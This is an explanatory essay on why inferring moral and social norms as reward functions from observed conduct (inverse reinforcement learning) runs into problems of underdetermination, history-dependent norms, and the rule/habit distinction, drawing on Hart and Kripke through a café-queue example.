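# Why moral norms resist being modeled as reward functions inferred from conduct

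## Norms, rewards and the proposal to learn values by watching people

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function from behavior. A program observes an agent, called the demonstrator, and searches for a function that assigns a number to each step so that the observed behavior comes close to maximizing the total. Researchers have used IRL to predict taxi drivers' routes and to study animal behavior. In the mid-2010s, some of them proposed a more ambitious use, having machines learn human values by watching what people do. Critics from machine ethics and cognitive science replied that much of human morality consists of norms, and that a reward function inferred from conduct represents norms poorly.

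### What a norm is

A norm is a standard that a community expects its members to follow and criticizes them for breaking. It can be a prohibition, an obligation or a permission. For example, people must not take goods from a shop without paying, and an adult who sees a small child fall in the street must help. A customer may pick up an item, look it over and put it back, and nobody has grounds to complain.

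*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) offers a definition written for engineers. It defines a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a given context, provided that enough people in the community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it too. This demand separates norms from habits. Many people put milk in their coffee, but they don't require it of each other, so it is only a widespread preference. Waiting in line to order the coffee is a norm because people also demand it of each other. The demand varies in strength, from frowning on an action to forbidding it.

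The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* puts more emphasis than Malle and colleagues do on the sanctions and social pressure that sustain norms. Malle and colleagues leave sanctions out of their definition because a community might uphold a norm without ever having to punish anyone. An observer of such a community would never see the norm enforced.

Queueing is closer to etiquette than to morality, and philosophers disagree about where the boundary between the two lies. The boundary matters little to the argument over IRL, because the difficulties arise for both moral and social norms, and the literature draws examples from both.

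### Choice as a Markov decision process

IRL's account of how agents choose comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and usually a reward for each move.

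In a café, for example, a customer is at the door, in the line, or served. At the door she can join the line or push in at the counter, and pushing in gets her a coffee at once. In the line she can only wait, and at each step she has an even chance of being served. Getting the coffee is worth 10 and every other move is worth 0.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. "Always join the line" is a policy, and so is "push in one time out of five". The usual measure for comparing policies is the expected discounted return, which *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) defines formally. It is the expected sum of the rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ to the power t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller γ makes later rewards count less. With γ at 0.9, pushing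 in brings the full 10 immediately. Joining the line brings, on average, 10 × (0.45 + 0.45² + 0.45³ + …), or 8.18, since each further step of waiting halves the chance and reduces the value by a tenth. If the reward counts only coffee, the best policy is to push in.

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. A customer in the line, for example, has the same chance of reaching the counter whether she has waited one minute or ten. A Markov reward likewise depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In the café, the designer can penalize a customer for pushing in at the moment she does it. Once she is in the state "served", however, no later reward can depend on how she got there, unless the designer splits that state in two.

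### From conduct back to reward

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the reverse problem. Given the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and observations of optimal behavior, the task is to find rewards that would make this behavior optimal. For a finite set of states, they derived an exact test of any candidate reward. The test computes how much each state is worth, under that reward, to a demonstrator who carries on as observed. The candidate passes if, in every state, no other action would lead to more valuable states, on average, than the observed action does.

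The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the test for a candidate reward function in matrix form. Let R list the rewards of the states, P the transition probabilities under the observed actions, and Q the probabilities under some alternative action. The values of the states are V = (I − γP)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix and γ is the discount factor. The candidate passes if (P − Q)V has no negative entry for any alternative action.

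Many candidates pass, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all conduct equally good. Ng and Russell therefore added rules of thumb for choosing among them. They preferred rewards that leave a wide gap between the observed action and the next best, and they kept rewards small, so that most states receive none. When the learner has only a sample of trajectories (recorded sequences of states and actions), it represents the reward as a weighted sum of features of the state. It then repeatedly computes the best policy for the current weights and adjusts the weights so that the demonstrator scores better than all the policies found so far.

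Suppose every customer in the café joins the line, and the learner is given the value of a coffee. It can infer that the penalty for pushing in is at least 1.82, the difference between 10 and 8.18, because customers would otherwise get more reward by pushing in, but any larger penalty fits their behavior equally well.

People do not behave optimally, though, and strict optimality leaves no room for lapses. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a probability. In their model the chance that the demonstrator takes a particular path is

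P(path) = exp(R(path)) / Z,

where R(path) is the total reward along the path and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Paths with equal totals are equally likely. A path whose total is 3 points higher is about 20 times as likely.

Many distributions over paths would reproduce the demonstrator's average features, such as miles of highway or number of left turns. The exponential is chosen because it has the highest entropy among them, so it builds in no preference beyond what those averages require. The program learns by finding the weights that make the observed paths most probable. At each round, it compares how often a feature occurs in the demonstrations with how often the current model predicts it, and adjusts that feature's weight in proportion to the difference.

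Ziebart and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using over 100,000 miles of location data and a road network of more than 300,000 segments. On 7,403 trips not used in training, the predicted route matched the driver's route for about 79 percent of the distance, compared with 72 percent for a model that predicted the fastest route. The result is good evidence that IRL can recover trade-offs among time, road type and awkward turns. A weighted sum describes such motives well, but the trial did not test whether it also describes norms.

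This simple formula suits worlds without chance. Where actions have uncertain outcomes, maximizing the entropy of whole paths would bias the model towards gambles. Gleave and Toyer explain the standard correction, maximum causal entropy, which conditions each choice only on what the agent knows at the time. In the corrected model, the demonstrator maximizes return plus a bonus for randomizing, and lapses count as random mistakes.

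In the café, the logarithm of the odds of joining the line rather than pushing in equals the difference in value between the two. If 95 customers in 100 join the line and 5 push in, the odds are 19 to 1 and the logarithm is 2.94. The inferred penalty for pushing in is therefore 1.82 + 2.94, or 4.76. The newer model thus estimates the penalty from how often customers push in, whereas the test of 2000 gave only a lower bound.

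### The proposal to align machines by observation

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, applied the idea to human values. They considered how to make the values of machines that act powerfully across many domains match those of people, a problem known as value alignment. They doubted that anyone could write the values out, and gave the law as an example. Nobody can yet turn an entire body of law into a utility function, which scores outcomes. A literal version would also work badly, because lawmakers write for people who apply the text case by case, using background values that a machine may lack. With ordinary reinforcement learning, a capable enough system might manipulate its own reward signal. They suggested in a single sentence that IRL "may offer a viable approach", and listed other methods beside it.

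Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, summarized the motive as a belief that explicit rules are too rigid to apply across many domains. That summary fits the passage on law, although Russell and his co-authors worried at least as much about the labor of writing the rules. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) gives an everyday example of rigidity. The computer scientist Dorsa Sadigh described getting stuck in San Francisco behind self-driving cars that had followed their programming and stalled to avoid a moving object, which was something like a plastic bag in the wind.

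Russell was more confident in a 2015 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*. He described a household robot that sees its owner get out of bed, grind brown beans in a noisy machine, do something complicated with steam and milk, and then look happy. The robot should learn that coffee is part of what the owner values in the morning. He hoped to prove that a machine could learn most human values, to the extent that behavior reveals them, with "some bits and pieces left in the corners". He also pointed to books, films and the web as records of what people do and how others judge it, including who wins medals and who goes to jail. These records include judgments about conduct, such as prison sentences, while the proposal that the critics attack relies on conduct alone.

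Researchers still use the idea. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines IRL with learning from preferences. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) describe reinforcement learning as the recent trend in machine ethics and complain that it has pushed aside the philosophical literature that used to be more central.

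### A shop full of thieves

Arnold and colleagues open their technical case against the proposal with an invented example. An agent with 50 dollars is in a shop with a trinket on a shelf. It can pick the trinket up, put it down, buy it or leave. The trinket is worth 60 to the agent and costs 30. The agent loses 0.1 for each time step it spends in the shop. If it takes the trinket without paying, it has some chance of getting caught, in which case it loses 100.

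If p is that chance, an agent that steals can expect 60 − 100p, and an agent that pays gets 60 − 30 = 30, ignoring the time cost. Stealing is therefore the better policy when p is below 0.3. (Paying takes one extra step, which raises the threshold to 0.301.) The value of the trinket cancels out, so as long as it is worth buying, stealing is better whenever p is less than the price divided by the penalty. At a one-in-ten risk, stealing brings 50 and paying brings 30, and a reinforcement learner will soon settle on stealing. A second program that applies IRL to the first one's behavior will infer a reward that favors stealing, and will steal too.

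This is a weak objection to IRL in particular. Arnold and colleagues themselves describe it as a general problem with learning morality by observation, and add only that IRL's opacity makes a badly taught system hard to retrain. Children also have bad teachers, as Malle and colleagues remark, and communities find ways to make up for them.

Russell answers more directly in a talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*, that a robot need not copy the bad behavior it sees and might even help people resist their temptations. His robot studies conduct to learn what people want, and how it then acts is a separate question. This answer works against simple imitation, but it does not help a designer who installs the inferred reward as the machine's own goal. It also assumes that the machine has some other way of telling a temptation from a value.

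### What remains when the teachers are good

Now suppose that every demonstrator behaves well. Four difficulties are left, and the rest of the debate divides along them.

Underdetermination means that the same observations fit several incompatible hypotheses equally well. In the shop, an agent that pays because it faces a 40 percent risk of getting caught behaves just like a customer who would not steal at any odds, until the risk falls. Gleave and Toyer note that some differences between candidate rewards are harmless because they never affect the best policy, while others do affect it, perhaps only in states that the demonstrator never visited.

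Norms and rewards also differ in form. A reward function puts every consideration on one scale, where a large enough gain can outweigh any finite penalty. A prohibition, as usually understood, rules out the action before anyone weighs the gains. The café model gave pushing in a penalty of 4.76, so under that model a customer who wanted her coffee badly enough would push in.

Many norms depend on history. Walking out with the trinket is theft only if the customer hasn't already paid for it. Arnold and colleagues built their shop so that the state records the purchase, which solves the problem there, but they also construct a three-state example with no such record, in which every Markov reward fails. They propose stating norms explicitly, in temporal logic where necessary, and letting the machine pursue reward only within them.

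Malle and colleagues observe that when people comply with a prohibition, there is typically no behavior to see. A recording of a thousand honest customers, for example, contains no thefts. Arnold and colleagues add that people have norms partly so that nobody needs to try forbidden acts to learn about them.

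## Why the same conduct fits many reward functions

A reward of zero everywhere passes Ng and Russell's (2000) test because it makes all conduct optimal. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that further observation cannot rule out this reward, because it passes the test in every environment.

Observers can rule out a reward of zero everywhere by assuming that the demonstrator wants something. They can also ignore two changes that never affect a choice: adding the same constant to the reward at every step, and multiplying all rewards by a positive number, which only changes the units. Amin and Singh treat these cases as matters of representation. They are more concerned with rewards that differ in substance but lead to the same behavior in the environment where the agent is observed. In their example, an agent in a maze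 always takes the shortest path to square x. The agent may get a reward only at x, or it may also get a small reward at square y, which lies on some of those paths.

A simple count gives the size of the problem. With n states and k actions in each, a reward that depends on the state and the action consists of nk numbers. A complete record of how often the agent takes each action supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. So n numbers stay free, one for each state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed what these free numbers are, for an agent that maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomizing. Pick any value v(s) for each state, and exactly one reward function produces the observed policy π together with those values:

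f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where λ is the weight of the bonus, T gives the transition probabilities and the sum runs over the next states s′. Conduct reveals how good an action is compared with the alternatives. It does not reveal how much of that comes at once and how much comes later.

### Moving reward from one step to another

Potential shaping is the best-known way to exploit this freedom. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and replace the reward R(s, a, s′) with

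R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. The leftover term at the far end shrinks to zero because γ is below 1, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The return of every path from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same. The derivation uses no transition probabilities, so it holds in any environment with the same discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999 (recounted in Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

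In the café example, the discount factor is still 0.9 and coffee is still worth 10. Pushing in carries the penalty of 4.76 inferred with the noisy model. The table gives this reward and two shaped versions of it. All potentials not named are zero.

| | Original reward | Φ(line) = 10 | Φ(door) = −4.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the line | 0 | 9 | 4.76 |
| Waiting a step without service | 0 | −1 | 0 |
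| Getting coffee from the line | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Pushing in and getting coffee | 5.24 | 5.24 | 10 |
| Total value of joining | 8.18 | 8.18 | 12.94 |
| Total value of pushing in | 5.24 | 5.24 | 10 |
| Difference | 2.94 | 2.94 | 2.94 |

With a potential of 10 on the line, the customer loves joining queues, dislikes standing in them and gets no reward from the coffee at the end. With a potential of −4.76 on the door, she gets no penalty for pushing in and a bonus for joining the line. All three customers behave identically, including in their lapses. The last version matters for norms because it treats pushing in as a failure to do a good deed, not as an offense. A community criticizes people for offenses but usually not for passing up a chance to do something admirable.

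### How much each model of behavior settles

How far conduct narrows the set of possible rewards depends on the behavioral model, which is the assumption about how an agent's reward leads to its actions. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly which rewards remain possible under three models. An optimal agent takes only the best actions. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value if the agent behaves optimally afterwards, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. A maximum causal entropy agent also randomizes, but its action values take into account that it will keep randomizing.

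Either kind of noisy conduct determines the reward up to two transformations, potential shaping and what Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution can raise the reward for some of an action's possible outcomes and lower it for others, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. It can also change the reward for impossible outcomes arbitrarily. Two reward functions produce the same noisy policy if and only if some combination of these transformations turns one into the other. This assumes that the observer knows β. If not, the scale of the reward is also undetermined, since an agent with doubled rewards and half the β behaves the same.

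Optimal conduct reveals less about the reward, determining it only up to what Skalse and colleagues call optimality-preserving transformations. Such a transformation assigns a new value to every state, then sets the rewards so that the actions that were best attain exactly that value and all others fall short of it by any amount. This is why the conduct of the café's customers, if none of them ever pushes in, fits any penalty above 1.82. An observer of a perfect agent learns which actions are best but almost nothing about how the rest compare. Skalse and Abate show that, outside the most trivial environments, two rewards can agree on every optimal action while ranking the other policies differently.

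Those results assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every state. Someone who only watches the agent learns nothing about states it cannot reach. If the agent is optimal, the observer also learns almost nothing about states it could enter but never does, because their rewards can vary freely as long as going there does not become worthwhile.

### Harmless at home, harmful abroad

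This ambiguity doesn't matter to a designer who uses the inferred reward where the demonstrations took place. Skalse and Abate also proved that if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational or a maximum causal entropy agent, and the transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same, every reward that fits its conduct ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. They called the ambiguity unproblematic in that case. For an optimal demonstrator, the compatible rewards at least agree on the best policies. A café robot could use the reward in any column of the table above and treat the queue as its teachers did.

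Suppose, however, that the other customers notice half the time when someone pushes in. A principled customer loses 4.76 whenever she pushes in. A cautious customer loses 9.52 if somebody notices and nothing otherwise. Both lose 4.76 on average, so both join the line 95 times in 100 and push in the other five. An observer in this café could not tell them apart, however long she watched.

In a café where nobody ever notices pushing in, a robot with the principled reward joins the line as often as before. With the cautious reward, pushing in is worth 10 and joining 8.18, so the robot pushes in about 86 times in 100, or every time if it always takes the best action. The two rewards differ only by S′-redistribution. A designer who forbids rewards that depend on the outcome of an action still has this problem, because the cautious customer's loss can attach to the state of having been noticed.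 The two customers still behave alike at home under the formula of Cao and colleagues.

The same conduct also fits reward functions other than those of these two characters. At home, the rewards for pushing in when noticed and when unnoticed only have to average 5.24, so the reward for pushing in unnoticed can be any number if the other reward offsets it. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that wherever an action's transition probabilities in the new environment differ from the old ones, a reward function that fits the old conduct can give that action any expected reward.

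Skalse and Abate measured the resulting gap on a scale where 1 is the greatest possible disagreement between two rewards about the ranking of policies. Among the rewards that fit a given policy in the original environment, some pair reaches 1 if the transition probabilities change even slightly in any state. The same happens when the discount factor changes, provided that actions affect what follows. In the table's example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 and the original reward values joining at 3.33 and pushing in at 5.24, so it pushes in. With the potential of 10 assigned to the line, it values joining at 8.67 and stays in the queue. The choices differ because the compensation for later rewards was calculated for a discount factor of 0.9.

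These are worst cases, and many of the reward functions behind them are bizarre. One could subtract 1,000 for being noticed and add about 1,010 for escaping notice. A learner that favors simple rewards would not choose it, and Skalse and Abate accept that such a preference can help if the true reward is probably simple too. The preference doesn't help much in the café, because people who respect queues and people who fear a scene are both ordinary, and their reward functions are similarly complex.

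### Watching the agent in more than one place

The obvious reply is to watch what the customer does in the café where nobody notices. The same method works for Amin and Singh's maze. An experimenter can move the walls to find out whether square y is rewarding, and how long the route to x must be before the agent settles for y.

Amin and Singh considered the extreme case of an experimenter who can set any transition probabilities. The experimenter first finds the agent's best and worst states through a knockout tournament, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between staying in one state and moving to another. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying put and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The α at which the agent is indifferent fixes that state's reward relative to the two extremes. Because many such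 choices fit into one environment, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. The procedure recovers the true reward to any precision, up to units and a constant. It requires an optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state and isn't the same everywhere. Amin and Singh themselves thought this much control over an agent's surroundings was unrealistic.

Cao and colleagues need much less. Two environments, or two discount factors in one environment, fix the reward up to a constant under these conditions:

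- Both agents have the same reward function and maximize it with the bonus for randomizing.
- The observer knows both policies, the transition probabilities, the discount factors and the weight of the bonus.
- The two decision problems are "value-distinguishing". In words, there is no way to shift reward between present and future that escapes detection in both, apart from adding a constant.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the last condition into a calculation. Their matrix has a block of rows for each action a, with I − γ₁T₁ₐ and I − γ₂T₂ₐ side by side, where T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ hold the transition probabilities in the two environments and γ₁ and γ₂ are the discount factors. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of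 states. The condition is often easy to meet. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35. If the environments differ only in their discount factors, the actions must lead to sufficiently different states.

Rolland and colleagues proved that no number of demonstrators can identify the reward when part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the agent and the rest of the state. A reward with a bonus for sunshine fits the same conduct as one without it, in every environment, because nothing the agent does affects the weather.

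They also showed that the inferred reward may still be good enough to use. Every reward that fits the observed agents yields the best policy in a new environment exactly when watching another agent there would not rule out any more rewards. In their grid world with wind, the reward was never identifiable, but four demonstrators in different winds were enough to find the best policy under any other wind. This works because the agent still can't control the wind. Suppose the café has a camera that switches on and off by itself. The customers can't do anything about it, so they behave the same whether or not they dislike being filmed. A robot that can reach the switch would act on a preference that no demonstration could have confirmed or refuted.

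For norms, the most doubtful of these conditions is that the reward stays the same from place to place. Malle and colleagues define a norm as an instruction for a given context, and a person who waits her turn in a café may push towards the stage at a concert without breaking any norm. A learner that assumes the two settings differ only in their dynamics may find no reward that fits both, or one that misdescribes both. The designer can include the setting in the state, but the café and the concert then have separate rewards, and her conduct at the concert no longer helps identify what she values in the café. Observing conduct in several environments narrows the set of possible rewards only to the extent that the observer already knows which environments share a norm.

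### Separating what an agent wants from how it plans

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the demonstrator turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

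For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof, which its authors call trivial, uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the same policy. In the café, the 95 customers who join the line might value queueing, or they might want to push in and be very bad at getting what they want. Observing them in more environments may not help, because an unknown planner can go wrong differently in each.

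A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together, and show that some absurd pairs are about as short as any:

- a planner that always returns the observed policy, with a reward of zero;
- a planner that takes the largest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for anything else;
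- a planner that takes the smallest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

The argument is that a few lines of code can turn any correct pair of planner and reward into any of the three absurd pairs. The code runs the planner on the reward to get the policy, then builds the absurd pair from that policy. Each absurd pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest pair that fits. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward takes just as little code. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a person who values queueing and acts sensibly from one who hates it and reliably picks what is worst by her own standards.

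The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a language built for the purpose the right answer could be the shortest. The proof therefore covers only languages that can express these few operations briefly, as ordinary ones can. The paper also conjectures that the pair people would recognize as correct is more complex than the absurd ones, so that a preference for simplicity would favor the wrong answer. The support for this is informal. A correct account would have to state, for instance, how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate and how much for wine, and people disagree about which choices are irrational. Even if the conjecture is false, the absurd pairs are still about as simple as the correct one, so simplicity can't identify the right answer.

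The observer needs what they call "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. People evidently share some of these, because they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. IRL assumes that people are optimal apart from random noise, and Ziebart and colleagues predicted taxi routes well using that assumption. The theorem does not undermine those predictions, but it does mean that the assumption cannot come from conduct alone. The assumption matters a good deal when the subject is a norm. The noisy model treats the five customers in 100 who push in as making random mistakes, but they may have had a train to catch, which everyone in the line would have accepted as an excuse.

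The theorems in this area apply to rewards of every kind. A reward function for a taxi driver's liking for highways can be shaped or redistributed without changing the conduct it predicts, just as one for respect for a queue can, and the driver's mistakes are as hard to tell from his wishes. Replacing rewards with rules would not obviously help, because a learner can also confuse an unknown constraint with an unknown reward, and some philosophers doubt that any finite run of behavior determines which rule a person is following. Underdetermination is therefore a reason for caution about learning any values from conduct, and a critic who claims that norms are harder to learn this way than other values needs an argument specific to norms.

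## Why a regularity in behavior is not yet a rule

Legal philosophy offers an argument that applies to norms but not to preferences in general. H. L. A. Hart distinguished rules from habits in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In the opening chapter, his example of a rule is that men in England take off their hats in church, and one of his examples of a mere habit is drinking tea at breakfast.

Hart set out the difference in a later chapter, *Sovereign and Subject*. A group has a habit as soon as its members' behavior converges. They need not think about the pattern or even know that it is general. For a rule to exist, members must also treat departures from the pattern as faults and as good reasons for criticism. Apart from a few hardened offenders, the people they criticize also accept that the criticism is justified. Hart called this attitude the internal aspect of rules and illustrated it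 with chess. Players all move the queen in the same way, and they also have views about how everyone ought to move it.

Hart held that a rule requires people to take a critical attitude to a pattern of behavior as a common standard. They show this attitude when they criticize others or themselves, and when they admit that such criticism is fair. Hart denied that this internal aspect of rules is a feeling, since a person can accept a rule without feeling compelled, and feeling compelled is not enough to make a rule. He left open how many members of a group must have the attitude, and compared the question to how many hairs a man may have and still be bald.

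A reward function has no obvious place for such an attitude. The principled customer in the café loses 4.76 whenever she pushes in, but that number describes only her own choices. It fits both a woman who regards the queue as a standard for everyone and one who dislikes pushing in, as she might dislike loud music, and has no opinion about what other people do. A designer could add a loss for seeing others push in, but someone who can't bear to watch people put milk in their coffee has that kind of loss too, without thinking those people have done anything wrong.

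### The observer at the traffic lights

In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, Hart described someone who watches a busy street and reports only that when the light turns red, the traffic will probably stop. This observer treats the light as a natural sign, as clouds are a sign of rain. The drivers treat it as a signal to stop, which gives them a reason to stop and a reason to criticize anyone who drives through it. Hart called the drivers' point of view internal and the observer's an external one.

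Hart's observer records reproofs and punishments as well as ordinary conduct. Over time he learns to predict when a deviation will meet with hostility, and he might use this knowledge to live in the group without getting into trouble. But he still cannot express that the violation justifies the hostility.

Hart also had a simpler objection to the legal theorists who defined an obligation as the likelihood of punishment. Suppose a man who has a duty to report for military service bribes the police and runs no risk of getting caught. It makes sense to say that he still has the duty, but under their definition this would be a contradiction.

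Ordinary English marks the same difference. We say that a man who gave his money to a gunman "was obliged" to hand it over, but not that he "had an obligation" to. The cautious customer, who joins the line because somebody might notice if she didn't, is obliged to queue in much the same sense. Hart thought any society is likely to contain people like her alongside people who accept the rules. He objected that the predictive theory defines the internal point of view out of existence.

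Hart allowed that outsiders can recognize rules too. An anthropologist, for example, can report that a group accepts a rule without personally accepting it. The observer at the traffic lights misses the rule because he leaves the group's acceptance of it out of his description.

A different objection to Hart is that he tied rules too closely to practice. *Practice and Theory in The Concept of Law* recounts that critics pointed to duties that go beyond what people practice, such as obligations to future generations. If they are right, even a full record of what people do and criticize would miss part of morality. The record need not miss any norms as Malle and colleagues define them, because under their definition a standard that nobody follows or demands is not yet a norm.

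### Plus and quus

Even when people plainly treat a pattern as a standard, it may not be clear which pattern they have in mind. Saul Kripke pressed this doubt in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the argument. Suppose that a speaker has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, called quus. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, writes it as

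x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

The sceptic tells her that she should answer 5 if she wants to use the word as she always has. Her past answers can't settle the matter, because plus and quus agree on all 3,249 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 56. Even if her record included 68 + 57 = 125, the sceptic could raise the limit from 57 to 100. The new function also gives 125, and differs from addition only when at least one of the numbers is 100 or more. Every higher limit gives another function, so infinitely many functions fit any finite record.

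She may reply that she learned a method and not just a set of examples. She adds two heaps of marbles by pushing them together and counting the result. Kripke's sceptic answers that she has also used the word "count" only finitely many times. Perhaps she meant "quount", which is to count a heap in the usual way unless one of the heaps combined to make it had 57 or more marbles, and then to say 5. Any instruction explaining the rule uses more words, which the sceptic can reinterpret in the same way.

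People's conduct in a queue also fits more than one rule. Suppose the café's line has never held more than 12 people. The customers' conduct fits both "join the back of the line" and "join the back of the line, unless it has more than 12 people in it, and then push in". If someone joined the back of a line of 13, that would rule out the second rule, but not a version with a limit of 13.

Kripke thought that anyone who sincerely proposed quus would be crazy. But since the proposal is logically possible, he held that some fact about the speaker must refute it, and he examined the candidate facts.

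### What the speaker would have said

On one account, her disposition settles what she means, so she means plus if she would give the sum whenever asked, including for numbers nobody has asked her about. This account should appeal to anyone who works with Markov decision processes, because a policy specifies what an agent would do in every state, visited or not.

Kripke objected that human dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before she finished reading them, so the sceptic can redefine quus to agree with plus on every pair she is disposed to add and to differ on other pairs. Someone who thinks her dispositions determine what she means may appeal to what she would say with a larger brain and a longer life. Kripke replied that nobody knows what she would say then, since the change might drive her mad. The defender of dispositions can stipulate that she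 would still intend to add, but that intention is what he was supposed to explain.

People also make mistakes. If a speaker often forgets to carry, she is disposed to give wrong answers, and the dispositional account implies that they are right answers for some other function. Kripke's most basic objection was that the meaning of "plus" bears on what she should say, whereas a disposition concerns what she will say.

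Finiteness is the smallest of these problems for the café, because a complete policy for three states is a short table. Mistakes are harder to deal with. The customers are disposed to push in 5 times in 100, but nobody would conclude that the café has a rule requiring people to push in at that rate. To infer the rule from the disposition, an observer has to know which part of the disposition is error, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the policy does not contain this information.

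Philosophers dispute whether meaning involves an "ought". Some hold that an answer can be correct without anyone being obliged to give it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke said in a 2021 seminar that he had only a hypothetical "ought" in mind, one that depends on what the speaker is trying to do. It is harder to dispute that a queuing norm involves an "ought", because a norm includes a demand by definition. An account of what customers are disposed to do in line therefore leaves out part of the norm.

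### Natural patterns

Another reply is that plus is a more natural function than quus. The usual comparison is with the invented color "grue", which applies to things that are green before some chosen date and blue afterwards. If that date is in the future, every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, yet people expect emeralds to stay green after it. David Lewis argued in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) that some properties really are more natural than others, and that this helps determine what people mean.

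Kripke had considered a weaker version, in which we conclude that the speaker meant plus because that is the simpler hypothesis. He objected that simplicity can help someone choose between two hypotheses about what the speaker meant, but can't supply the fact that would make either one true. Lewis's version avoids this objection by making naturalness part of that fact.

In practice, a learner can hardly do without a preference for natural patterns. That preference works better here than it did for Armstrong and Mindermann's planners, because their absurd pairs are about as short as the sensible one, while a program for quus normally needs an extra clause. But many real norms look rather like quus. In most of the United States a driver may turn right at a red light after stopping, but in New York City only where a sign allows it. Supermarkets have lanes for ten items or fewer. Hart's rule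 about hats applies only to men. A learner with a strong preference for simple patterns would tend to get all of these wrong.

Naturalness also doesn't distinguish rules from habits. Drinking tea at breakfast, which is a habit, is at least as natural a pattern as taking off one's hat in church, which is a rule. Planets have very simple orbits, but if one departed from its orbit, astronomers would revise their theory rather than blame the planet.

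### Room for a mistake

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom used the sceptic's point against regularity theories, which hold that a community's norm is the pattern in its members' behavior and that acting correctly means fitting that pattern. Brandom objected that any stretch of behavior fits more than one pattern, so whatever a person does next will continue some patterns and break others.

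Suppose 95 of 100 customers join the line and 5 push in. One pattern is that customers join the line, and five people broke it. Another is that customers join the line except in certain circumstances, described in enough detail to pick out exactly those five occasions. If the second pattern is the norm, nobody did anything wrong. Anyone who thinks norms are regularities in behavior therefore has to say which pattern counts. Choosing the one that customers ought to follow assumes the norm that was supposed to be explained, but if any pattern will do, no conduct could be a mistake.

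The noisy model used in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) allows for exceptions to a regularity by treating them as random mistakes. But an action can be unusual, or bad for the person who does it, without being wrong. Suppose half the customers in a café start pushing into the queue. The logarithm of the odds is now zero, so the inferred penalty falls from 4.76 to 1.82. The model gives the same figure whether people have stopped caring about the queue or half of them are breaking the norm and infuriating the rest.

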